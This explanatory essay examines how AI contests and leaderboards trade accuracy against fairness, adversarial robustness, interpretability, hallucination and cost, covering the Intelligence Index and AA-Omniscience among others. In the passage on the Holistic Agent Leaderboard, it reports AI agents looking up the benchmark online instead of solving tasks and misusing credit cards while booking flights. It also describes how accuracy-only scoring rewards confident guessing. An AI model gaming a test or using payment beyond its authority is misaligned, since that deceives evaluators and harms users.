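In the lending example from Gupta and colleagues, complete equality between groups cost the lender far more than ensuring a good outcome for the worst-off group. The cost also depended on the type of decision rule allowed. With one approval threshold for everybody, the lender had to accept a substantial loss to get close to equality. Separate thresholds for each group made near-equality possible at a lower cost, and deciding some cases partly by chance lowered the cost further.

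They also found that policies with the best balance between accuracy and equal true positive rates often did poorly when judged directly on the lender's profit and the applicants' benefit. A trade-off on a contest's leaderboard may therefore be larger or smaller than the one users would face.

### Robustness: unfamiliar inputs and hostile ones

More accurate models are usually also more robust to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested many models on data like their training data and on data from a different source, including new photographs of everyday objects, satellite images from other years and regions, and wildlife camera pictures from new places. In most cases, accuracy on one rose almost linearly with accuracy on the other. The relation was much weaker for tissue samples from a different hospital and for some kinds of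 artificial image damage.

A contest can pick the wrong winner even when the correlation is strong, because a correlation across hundreds of models, from poor to excellent, is a weak guide to the order of a few nearly equal ones. In the Global Wheat Challenge, for example, the leading entries changed places when the organisers re-scored them by region.

Making a model more robust can lower its accuracy when it means giving up a shortcut. A model that has learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays may do better at the hospital it was trained on, and removing the word would lower its accuracy there even if the model then worked better elsewhere. Removing a feature can lower accuracy even when the remaining information fully determines the answer. If a model has more parameters than training examples, many solutions fit the training data, and training without that feature can lead to a worse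 one.

Robustness to deliberate attacks has a clearer price. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that in some tasks no model can have both. Their construction works like this, with numbers filled in:

1. One strong clue, either +1 or −1, points to the right answer 95% of the time.
2. Each of 900 weak clues averages +0.1 for one answer and −0.1 for the other, with random noise whose standard deviation is 1.
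3. A model that averages the weak clues is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels out.
4. An attacker who can change every clue by 0.2 reverses the weak clues' averages, and that model is then right only 0.1% of the time.
5. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1.

In this task, a model with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, however it is trained. A model that exceeds 19% under attack must therefore give up some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

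Researchers disagree about whether real tasks resemble this one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured distances between pictures in standard image collections and found that pictures of different things were further apart than the attacks could move them. A model that is both accurate and robust must therefore exist for those collections, and they attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods. But developers may not know how to find such a model from a limited number of examples.

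In practice, the early losses of accuracy were considerable. Madry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in images altered to fool it. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. An organiser who adds an attack test to a contest should expect some loss of accuracy. If the added test uses images from new places instead, the most accurate entries may also be the most robust.

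### Interpretability: cheap for tables, unclear for images

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data consists of meaningful variables, such as age, income or number of late payments. With such data, many models are about equally accurate, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple enough to understand. Her team's loan model supports this. It was slightly more accurate than the best black boxes, but the difference is small enough to treat as a tie. On a test set of 2,000 applicants, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

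How much a readable model gives up depends on how short it has to be. The six-question model that won the same contest was two percentage points less accurate than her team's longer one, and a short formula that did well in SRBench left out most of the variables that mattered.

The argument is harder to apply to photographs, sound or text, where a single pixel or letter means little and a model has to build its own variables from thousands of them. The three leading teams in the face recognition contest all used networks with dozens of layers, and two of them combined several models. Jigsaw's winners used language models that were large for their time. But neither contest gave points for interpretability, so entrants had no reason to try a readable model, and the results can't show how much less accurate one would have been.

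## Do leaderboards for large AI models weigh more than accuracy?

Most of the contests described so far ran for a few months and then named a winner. Leaderboards for large language models have no end date, and as of late 2026 several score models on more than accuracy. Most of the added measures concern reliability and cost. The best-known rankings still leave out fairness between groups, robustness to attack and interpretability.

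### Nine tests in one index

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes one of the most widely cited rankings, the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5 as a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% |
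| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across several business apps) | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual questions) | 15% |
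| General | HLE-Diamond (expert-level questions) | 10% |

Two of the tests penalize careless work even when a model completes most of the task. AutomationBench-AA gives credit for the share of a task's objectives a model completes, but gives zero for the task if the model breaks a guardrail, meaning something that was in order at the start and should have stayed that way. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any blocking check.

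The index is a weighted sum, so a gain on one test can offset a loss on another at a fixed rate. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a scale from chess that turns head-to-head comparisons into numbers. The index converts 500 Elo points to 0 and 2,500 to 1, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points. A model would have to cut its rate of wrong guesses on AA-Omniscience by 15 percentage points to gain as much. The range is fixed and the company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so adding new models doesn't change older scores, as it can under min-max scaling.

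The choice of tests matters at least as much as the weights. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's model of that name tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points. In October, Artificial Analysis dropped or replaced more than half of the tests behind those scores. GPT-6 Astra was six or seven points ahead on the revised set of tests, judging by the differences Artificial Analysis published with later releases.

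None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index measures fairness between groups, resistance to attacks or interpretability. The phrase "emphasizes fairness" on its methodology page refers to testing all models under the same conditions. The index is also mainly in English. Artificial Analysis tests 16 languages separately, so a model could serve Yoruba speakers far worse than English speakers without scoring lower on the index.

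### Why guessing pays

On most tests of knowledge, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never less than the zero earned by declining. A model that always guesses will therefore beat an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, the expected value of a guess is:

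p − c × (1 − p)

Guessing then raises the expected score only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model's confidence must therefore be above 50% when the penalty is 1, and above 90% when the penalty is 9.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
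| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that scoring that doesn't penalise wrong answers is a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Some errors arise early in training, when a model can't distinguish a false statement from a true one. They persist because developers then optimise models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. They want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring because they doubt that more hallucination tests can offset the many popular tests that reward guessing.

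Penalizing wrong answers doesn't suit every task. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it pointed out that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in programming. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a drug dose may have no way to check the answer.

### The most accurate models also guess the most

AA-Omniscience puts 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software to each model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures:

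- **Accuracy:** the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate:** wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model doesn't answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals.
- **Net score:** the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining costs nothing, so this is a penalty of 1.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%, which means that when the model doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time. The rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. The table combines this rate with figures from the test's own page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Numbers marked with a tilde (~) are calculated from the published ones.

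| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ~57% | ~12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ~65–79% | 59% | ~12–21% | ~44–67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | 50% | ~17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | ~5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | ~2% | 46 |

Ranking these models by hallucination rate almost reverses their order on accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, and Argon is last of the five. But Argon answers only one question in 50 incorrectly, while GPT-6.2 Astra answers at least one in eight or nine incorrectly. The ranking by net score falls between the other two. It puts Carbon ahead of Opus 5.5, which answers more questions correctly but also makes more than three times as many errors.

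Ranking models by hallucination rate alone would work badly, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero, just as a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no fairness gap. The third-lowest rate on the test's page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

The net score avoids that problem, but setting the penalty at 1 point for each wrong answer is still a value judgement. On the September version of the test, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and about 8% wrongly, for a net score of 42. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and about 19% wrongly, for a net score of 43. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a right answer does good, Argon is clearly better. With a penalty of 9, Argon would score about −18 and GPT-6 Astra about −107. A student who checks every fact might still prefer GPT-6 Astra because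 it answers more questions correctly.

### How the index can punish a right answer

The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, rather than using the net score. This changes the order again. Argon gets about 4.8 points for accuracy and 4.8 for its low hallucination rate, or 9.6 out of 15. Opus 5.5 gets about 6.5 and 2.5, or 9.0, although its net score is higher than Argon's. A model that declined every question would get 5 points out of 15 but a net score of zero.

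The formula also has a small flaw: a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, and it declines or partly answers the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or 57%, and the test contributes 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points to its index. If an improved version declined 1% fewer of the test's questions and answered those correctly instead, its accuracy would rise to 80%. But its hallucination rate would also rise, to 12/20, or 60%, because the same number of errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The test's contribution would fall to 8 + 2 = 10.00 points.

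The loss of 0.04 points is too small to tempt anyone to withhold right answers. Still, a better model shouldn't score lower, and the effect grows as models become more accurate. Artificial Analysis could avoid this problem by replacing the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly, which doesn't change when a refusal becomes a right answer.

Some developers have sharply reduced wrong guesses since the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that Google cut the rate of wrong guesses from 88% to 50% between two versions of its model, while accuracy hardly changed. The net score rose by 17 points, which a ranking on accuracy would not have shown. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI lowered its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, also without losing accuracy.

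These falls fit the argument of Kalai and colleagues, but the new scoring may not have caused them, since developers also have customers who complain about invented facts. Most recently, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the current version of the test. That increase lowered the OpenAI model's index score by about 0.45 points, but its total still rose by 5. Because the rate has a weight of only 5%, the index only weakly discourages guessing.

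### Cost appears beside the score

Artificial Analysis also reports the cost of running each model through the index, but doesn't include it in the score. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis plots score against cost and marks the Pareto front, where it says most of the models are OpenAI's, with some from Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promises better results with fewer output tokens, the chunks of text that users pay for.

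Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which does something similar for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It lists each agent's accuracy and cost and marks those on the Pareto front. In a 2025 paper, the Princeton team described 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Setting a model to reason for longer, which can cost more, lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons.

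The team also used a language model to search the records of these runs for odd behaviour, and found problems that accuracy and cost would not have revealed. Some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards when booking flights.

ARC Prize, the puzzle contest with a limit on computing, also has a public leaderboard that plots accuracy against cost per task. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of the puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Accuracy alone would not have shown how much more computing the last 12 points required. Costs have since fallen quickly. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article on Google's release of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 77.1% of the harder second version at $0.96 per task, up from 31.1% for its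 predecessor.

Cost is easier to add to a leaderboard than fairness because everyone measures it in dollars and agrees that less is better. Users can also decide for themselves how much to pay for an extra point, whereas an unfair model often harms people who didn't choose it.

### A contest that scored fairness and robustness automatically

The NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge included fairness and robustness in its ranking. Each team had one day and one graphics processor to adapt an openly available language model to a wide range of tasks. The organisers scored the results with part of HELM, Stanford's benchmark, first on public tasks and then on tasks the teams hadn't seen.

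HELM measures robustness by making small changes to the test questions, such as typing errors. It measures fairness with other changes, such as rewriting a question in another dialect. For both measures, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers the original and the altered versions correctly. These scores take little compute, and a model earns little credit by giving the same useless answer every time.

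But they are largely accuracy scores under slightly different conditions, like the bias measures in Jigsaw's contest on toxic comments, so they would tend to rise with accuracy even when it rose for the wrong reason. In their 2025 retrospective, the organisers report that the top models had considerably overfitted the public benchmarks, which the hidden tasks exposed. These robustness scores offer little protection against overfitting, because a model that has memorised a public question will probably still recognise it with two letters swapped. The organisers also found that the winners had used standard software and put most of their effort into choosing training data.

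AA-Omniscience shows no sign of this kind of overfitting. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions in October 2026. The models' net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and on average the models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have done better on them.

### Where fairness and safety have gone

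The original HELM of 2022 reported seven kinds of measurement, including robustness, fairness and bias. Its successors split these measurements up. HELM Capabilities covers knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and mathematics. HELM Safety, which Stanford launched in 2024 as a separate leaderboard with its own ranking, includes BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and HarmBench, which tests whether a model will help with harmful requests.

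Other organisations have built separate safety rankings. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from poor to excellent on how they handle hazardous requests. COMPL-AI is the broadest. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in 2024 to turn the European Union's AI Act into automated tests. They applied it to 12 language models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety and fairness.

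COMPL-AI even has a category for interpretability, but it uses a proxy, testing whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful and closely related to what AA-Omniscience measures, but a model could be perfectly calibrated even if nobody understood how it reached any of its answers.

There is better evidence that people use the general rankings than that they use these specialised ones. In the talk *State of the AI Model Landscape* (Conffab, June 2026), a co-founder of Artificial Analysis says that its website helps millions of users choose between models, and that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all referred to its results in recent launches. These claims are his own, and the company's main rankings measure capability. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6.2 has a section on safety and alignment, but it comes after professional work, web design, coding and cybersecurity.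 None of this shows how many buyers check a fairness score before they choose a model.

### The case for one headline number

A single score makes it harder for developers to promote a model by citing only the tests where it did best. In the autumn of 2026, Argon led on business automation, Carbon came first in four of the nine tests in the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra led on building 3D scenes and on robotics, so all three could be advertised as coming first at something. A fixed formula puts them on the same scale, and a buyer with no time to study nine tests can use it to draw up a shortlist.

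A single score also makes progress over time much easier to follow than a table of separate results does. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, which allows comparisons between models that were never run on the same tests. It gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 126.2, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from September 2024, a score of 132.7, though the margins of error it publishes for the two models overlap slightly.

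Kalai and colleagues' argument also supports having a headline number, provided that it includes the right things. If developers mostly optimise for the main score, a criterion in a separate table will have little influence on them. Artificial Analysis gives its hallucination measure a small weight in the index, but does not include fairness or robustness to attack.

Combining scores into a single total loses detail. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall in the index but 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. Relying on the total would lead an office manager to underestimate the model and a physicist to overestimate it.

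Artificial Analysis offers a partial remedy: separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each index weights capabilities by how often they come up in that field's real tasks, according to the company's *Capability Indexes Methodology*. The finance index, for example, gives 30% to long office projects and 25% to business knowledge. Each reader still gets a single score, and the weights are based on actual work. But they don't reflect how much harm an error could do. A nurse may look up a hundred routine facts for every dangerous drug interaction, and weighting by frequency would give the interaction a hundredth of the weight of the routine facts.
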